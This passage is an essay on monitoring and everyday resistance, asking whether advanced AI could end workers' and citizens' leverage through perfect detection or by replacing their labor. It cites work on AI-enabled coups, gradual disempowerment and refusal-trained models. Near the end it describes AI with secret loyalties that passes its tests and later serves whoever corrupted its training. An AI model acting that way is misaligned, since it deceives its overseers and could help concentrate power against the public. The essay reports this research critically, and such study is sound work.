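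Truck drivers responded differently to monitoring. Since December 18, 2017, the United States has required nearly all large trucks to carry electronic devices that record drivers' working hours, replacing paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021; the first author is Alex Scott, not James C. Scott) examined what followed, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier.

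Drivers complied more with the limits on hours that the device measured. Among carriers with a single truck, violations fell by 43 percent, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. In EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), the researchers wrote that the worst violations fell by roughly 36 percent at first and by more than 50 percent once the authorities enforced the rule strictly.

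But the same single-truck carriers had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Drivers earn more by covering more miles, so they probably drove faster because they had fewer hours available. Criminologists call this shift from one kind of violation to another offense displacement. The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, but crashes among small carriers did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported an increase of 11.6 percent for independent owner-operators. It is less certain that the devices caused the extra crashes than that they improved compliance with the hours rule.

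Falsifying a logbook is false compliance, but speeding is ordinary rule-breaking that endangers other people, so it would be odd to celebrate it as a weapon of the weak. The comparison with the waiters is still useful because drivers and waiters both lost income when monitoring arrived and tried to earn it back in whatever way their pay rewarded. Waiters did this by selling more, which suited the restaurant. A warehouse picker on a fixed hourly wage has no such way to make up for a lost break.

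Monitoring doesn't always shift misconduct elsewhere. Pierce and colleagues cite a study in which teachers whose attendance was monitored did not slack off in other ways.

### Averages, and monitoring by AI

Across many workplaces, monitoring seems to achieve little on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 samples and found almost no correlation between electronic monitoring and performance (*r* = −0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). Monitored employees reported slightly more stress (*r* = 0.11) and engaged in slightly more counterproductive behavior (*r* = 0.09), which includes working less than agreed and wasting the employer's resources.

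The last figure counts against the view that monitoring suppresses foot-dragging. It doesn't prove that monitoring provokes it, since employers may watch more closely where they already have trouble. The category also includes humiliating a coworker, which isn't resistance. An average near zero can hide large effects in particular places, as in the restaurants.

The effects of monitoring also depend on its kind. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an early version of an analysis that Ravid, White and colleagues published in 2023, found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance.

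Most of this research concerns older technology, but in a recent paper, *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) ask why workers comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it. They stress decontextualization, where a system judges behavior without regard to the circumstances. Schlund and Zitek had similarly suggested that people fear an algorithm will misread them and make no allowances. Van Zoonen and colleagues surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves, which provides good evidence about attitudes but can't show whether a more capable system would catch people who resist.

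These studies describe fewer clear cases of monitoring leading to open conflict. Schlund and Zitek mention students who sued and organized protests over software that watches them during exams. Strikes by delivery riders are weaker evidence, because the managers thought the riders struck mainly over pay.

### Changing the system openly

Some workers have changed the monitoring itself. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them within a firm. Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, reviews case studies from logistics, manufacturing, retail and call centers in which these councils influenced, or had the potential to influence, how employers used algorithms. The councils make their demands openly, so this is not everyday resistance. A negotiated limit on monitoring doesn't depend on secrecy, unlike a courier's trick, which works only until the platform discovers it.

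The effect of monitoring depends on workers' bargaining power. Wood describes research on wearable devices that guide and record manual work. In labor-intensive workplaces where employees had little bargaining power, the devices standardized tasks, left workers fewer decisions to make and led to staff cuts. Where employees had strong bargaining power, the standardization made their work less intense. Works councils achieved little where few employees belonged to a union and collective bargaining was limited, and self-employed couriers generally have no works council.

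## Could advanced AI remove the weapons of the weak, and who would gain?

Writers who fear that AI will concentrate power give two reasons why ordinary people might lose the means to resist. The detection argument is that AI could make it easy to catch anyone who breaks a rule. The dependence argument is that AI could do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, so that nobody needs their cooperation. A works council, for example, can bargain only while the employer needs its workers. The two arguments often appear in the same article, but they rest on different premises, and the dependence argument is harder to answer.

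### If the authorities could catch everyone

*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, compares future surveillance to speed cameras that can enforce any rule. If someone littered or jaywalked, the system would recognize them, add the offense to their government record and fine them immediately. This would come close to perfect enforcement, in which the authorities detect and punish every violation.

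The essay doesn't mention Scott, but such a system would take away much of what protected his villagers. They could no longer hide, and enforcement would cost little. Their neighbors' silence would also matter less, because cameras would make witnesses unnecessary. In *Points of Resistance and Departure*, a 2010 interview, Scott told Holtzman and Hughes that English villagers took rabbits, fish and firewood from aristocratic land for some two centuries, and that the authorities could rarely get one villager to testify against another.

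The argument works only if the system can link each act to the right person, so anonymity has to end in messages and payments as well as on the street. The system must also recognize a breach. That is difficult with false compliance, which looks like obedience, and with foot-dragging, since a slow worker may just be tired. Finally, the authorities have to act on what they know. Scott mentioned Christiania, a squatter settlement in Copenhagen that became self-governing. Everyone knew where it was, but the Danish state decided that crushing it wasn't worth the trouble.

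Detecting everything might therefore lead to selective punishment instead of perfect enforcement. The law professor Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, points out that pervasive surveillance could give American police grounds to arrest almost anyone for speeding or jaywalking, and they could then choose whom to arrest. For a critic of the government, that may be worse than fining everybody.

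The essay on Schneier's blog focuses most on social change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely thought immoral. Public opinion, and then the law, changed only after a counterculture had broken the law and shown other people that morality could change. People who expect a camera to record them will be less willing to experiment, even if fines are rare.

Scott similarly told Palacios Cerezales, Duarte and colleagues (2013), in *Egalitarianism, the teachings of fieldwork and anarchist calisthenics*, that people should break a small law every two or three days to stay in shape for the day when they have to break a big one. In 1991, he had watched about sixty people in the East German city of Neubrandenburg wait several minutes at a red light with no car in sight. Instant fines would make breaking small laws for practice expensive.

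The two examples show that lawbreaking came before reform, but not that reform depended on it. Campaigners also argued openly for both reforms. Surveillance could well make social progress slower and more dangerous for the people who go first, but the essay's claim that it could make progress impossible is too strong.

### If nobody needed them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens. They argue that governments have served citizens tolerably well partly because they needed those citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. They draw this history from Charles Tilly's work on state formation, so their argument parallels Scott's rather than building on it.

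Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes that AI will replace people in nearly all work, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced them in particular tasks. Competition would then push companies and governments to adopt it. Wages, which have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, would shrink toward nothing, and taxes would come mainly from AI profits. Governments would then have less reason to make concessions to their citizens. The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and is less accountable to people it barely taxes. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so workers might have little warning.

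It also would not be enough for governments to share out the proceeds, because people who live on state payments would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Tokson applies the argument to the police and the army. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and legislators pushed them back. A spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked if he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down. Automated forces would feel no shame, their commander would need to win over far fewer people, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Police robots have not yet replaced officers to that extent. Some in China can recognize and follow a wanted person, but then they wait for the police.

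Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this furthest. It argues that even dictators rely on other people, but a leader with an AI workforce loyal only to him could seize power without them. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him. This assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI that outperforms top human experts, capabilities the paper describes as far beyond the systems of 2025.

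None of this requires good surveillance. A soldier who deserts, a clerk who drags his feet and a farmer who hides grain are withholding labor or goods. If the ruler doesn't need what they withhold, they gain no leverage, even if nobody finds out. In Sedaka, the large farmers had seen through the women's excuses long before they found anyone else to plant the rice.

But people can use some weapons of the weak even when nobody needs their labor. A person without a job can still steal, squat on land or damage a machine, and the owner can stop them only by catching them or keeping them out. A ruler who wanted to end everyday resistance altogether would need both a cheap way to detect it and a replacement for people's work.

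Kedah's farmers could evade the tithe largely because the ruling party needed their votes. Automation doesn't abolish elections, so citizens might keep that leverage. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form but to matter less, since a government that needs its citizens less has less to lose by taking away their liberties. This political prediction is plausible, but voters could prevent it while they still have power.

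Writers also disagree about who would gain. Forethought worries about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Tokson includes local officials, such as a sheriff who controls an automated police force. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power might pass to AI systems themselves, leaving even politicians with little control over decisions made in their name.

### Scott's precedent in the hills

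Scott's later work describes how the weak lost one very old way of escaping the state. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott (2009) tells the history of Zomia, a mountainous region of Asia the size of Europe. For two thousand years, people fled there from slavery, conscription, taxes and war in the lowland states. In Scott's account, this ended when roads, railways, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. He concludes that the future of freedom lies in "taming Leviathan, not evading it," where Leviathan is the state. When Holtzman and Hughes quoted this line to him a year later, Scott said he had more sympathy for autonomous communities than it implied.

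The precedent supports the detection argument better than the dependence argument. Technology extended what states could see and reach, but they still wanted the hill people's labor and taxes. Extending that reach also took a set of technologies rather than one invention.

Scott doesn't discuss digital surveillance in his interviews of 2010, 2012 and 2017. He comes closest in the 2017 interview, published as *Interview with James C. Scott* (Scott and Vinthagen, 2020), where he says that Palestinians have lived with surveillance and danger for decades and so "have always had to work around these situations." He is explaining why some groups resist more than others, and doesn't mention technology. A machine-written book, *James C. Scott - On AI*, imitates him and is not evidence of his views.

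### How many innocent people would a detector flag?

Writers on AI who cite Scott tend to use *Seeing Like a State*, his 1998 book about governments that simplify society to make it "legible," or easy to count and control. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (Schneier on Security, 2024) applies the book to life organized by software. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, Journal of Democracy, 2026) uses it to argue that surveillance will fall short, because simplified categories conflict with local knowledge and people learn to avoid them.

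Their main argument is statistical. Suppose a government screens 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are resisters, with a detector that misses 1 percent of resisters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 resisters and misses ten. It also flags 99,990 of the other 9,999,000 people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a resister. The government can raise the threshold for suspicion to spare innocent people, but then it will miss more resisters.

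Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this. That is true if the error rate is fixed, but a better detector makes fewer errors. One that erred only 0.01 percent of the time would flag about 1,000 resisters and 1,000 innocent people.

Cheap follow-up checks would help the government just as much. If it ran a second test with the same 1 percent error rate on everyone flagged, about 980 resisters and 1,000 innocent people would remain, and after a third test, about 970 and 10. These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes, but a second system that reads the same ambiguous messages may repeat the first one's errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human reviewers to be the bottleneck. At an hour per case, the first round of about 101,000 cases would occupy about fifty officers for a year. AI that can read messages and answer questions about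 them would remove much of that work.

The calculation also offers less protection to everyday resisters than to dissidents, because everyday resistance is often common. In Kedah, evading the tithe was normal. If half of 10 million people cheated on a tax, the same detector would correctly flag 4.95 million of them and wrongly accuse only 50,000 others. Tax collectors also need to measure the harvest of a taxpayer whose name they already have, rather than identify unknown enemies. That is closer to the kind of task for which Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is reliable.

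Their other objections are stronger. People adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behavior goes out of date. Local officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. A ruler could reduce that distortion by replacing the officials with AI, but that would again end the ruler's dependence on people as well as improve detection.

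### Protest under surveillance

There is some evidence that surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and co-authors compared Chinese government purchases of facial-recognition technology with records of unrest. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. But the study measures open protest, so it can't show what happened to everyday resistance. People who stop demonstrating may still evade taxes or work slowly, and might even do so more.

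Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how surveillance can also produce grievances. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. Some got red codes with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In Henan in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest after a corruption scandal. That November, people in several cities protested the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. The government detained some protesters. It eased the restrictions on December 7, although it also had economic reasons to do so.

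Scott would not have been surprised that people with no quiet way out turn to open protest. He wrote in *Weapons of the Weak* that peasants who give up their usual tactics for open defiance are generally showing great desperation. But he also thought that open protest grows out of hidden solidarity. He told Holtzman and Hughes about waitresses at a New Haven restaurant whose owners demanded sexual favors. One evening a waitress dropped a tray of food on the floor after an owner insulted her, and within five minutes the staff were picketing outside. They could act so fast because they had shared their hatred of the owners for years. If surveillance stops people from confiding in one another, it may prevent open revolt too.

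A revolt may fail even if surveillance does not prevent it. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using extreme violence, which Anastasopoulos and Lian say may have killed more than thirty thousand people. It still needed men who would shoot protesters, and the soldiers in Seoul had not done so. A government with an automated force would not have to worry about whether soldiers would obey.

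### Could AI help the weak?

Resisters can use AI too. Couriers already use bots, and Anastasopoulos and Lian expect citizens to get better tools as they learn how surveillance works. How much this helps depends on who has the best systems. Forethought warns that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and run millions of copies of it. Better tools for hiding also don't make employers need the workers they have replaced.

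Some evasion arguably should end. Elites hide land and income too, and officials use foot-dragging against the poor. Scott told Vinthagen that Massachusetts had once cut welfare spending without changing the law, by making the forms long and the office hours inconvenient so that few eligible people would collect benefits. An automated office could pay everyone who qualifies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI-run government might reduce petty corruption and raise more tax revenue. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt expects AI's capacity for enforcement both to strengthen and to undermine institutions that rest on the rule of law.

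The benefit depends on whether anyone can enforce the rules against the people who run the system. In Henan, officials used the health codes against depositors after a scandal at the banks. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including license plate cameras in the United States and a policing platform in China. It found that systems under central executive control, particularly in the military and security services, often escaped formal oversight. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible. Democracies had some of the same problems as autocracies.

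### AI that refuses

One proposal is that AI systems that replace soldiers and officials should be able to refuse orders, as people can. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. Anthropic has adopted a version of this for its AI model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. A passage quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters." Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

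The proposal addresses the dependence argument directly, because a would-be dictator would again need cooperation that he might not get. It could work better than human conscience in one respect, since a refusal trained into a model applies to every copy, whereas a general refused by one soldier can look for a more willing one.

The same uniformity is a weakness, because whoever retrains the model changes every copy at once, whereas a general can't rewrite his soldiers' consciences. A Lawfare article objects that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for shaping the model rather than a binding commitment by the company. Anthropic can also amend it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says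 it is far too early to make that difficult, because the document is at best a second draft and will need corrections.

Someone also has to decide which uses of power are illegitimate. A University of Oxford commentary notes that the document doesn't explicitly mention human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration. Forethought gives the example of a military robot trained to follow both the law and the head of state. If its makers don't settle which comes first, it might obey an illegal order.

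An AI's refusal can also be a pretense. Forethought describes AI with secret loyalties, which would pass its tests and later serve whoever had corrupted its training. Researchers have already built small-scale models that hide their aims like this. Forethought recommends that outsiders audit the models and the training data, and that governments have several independent suppliers of military AI. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no leader could remove some of them alone, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service.
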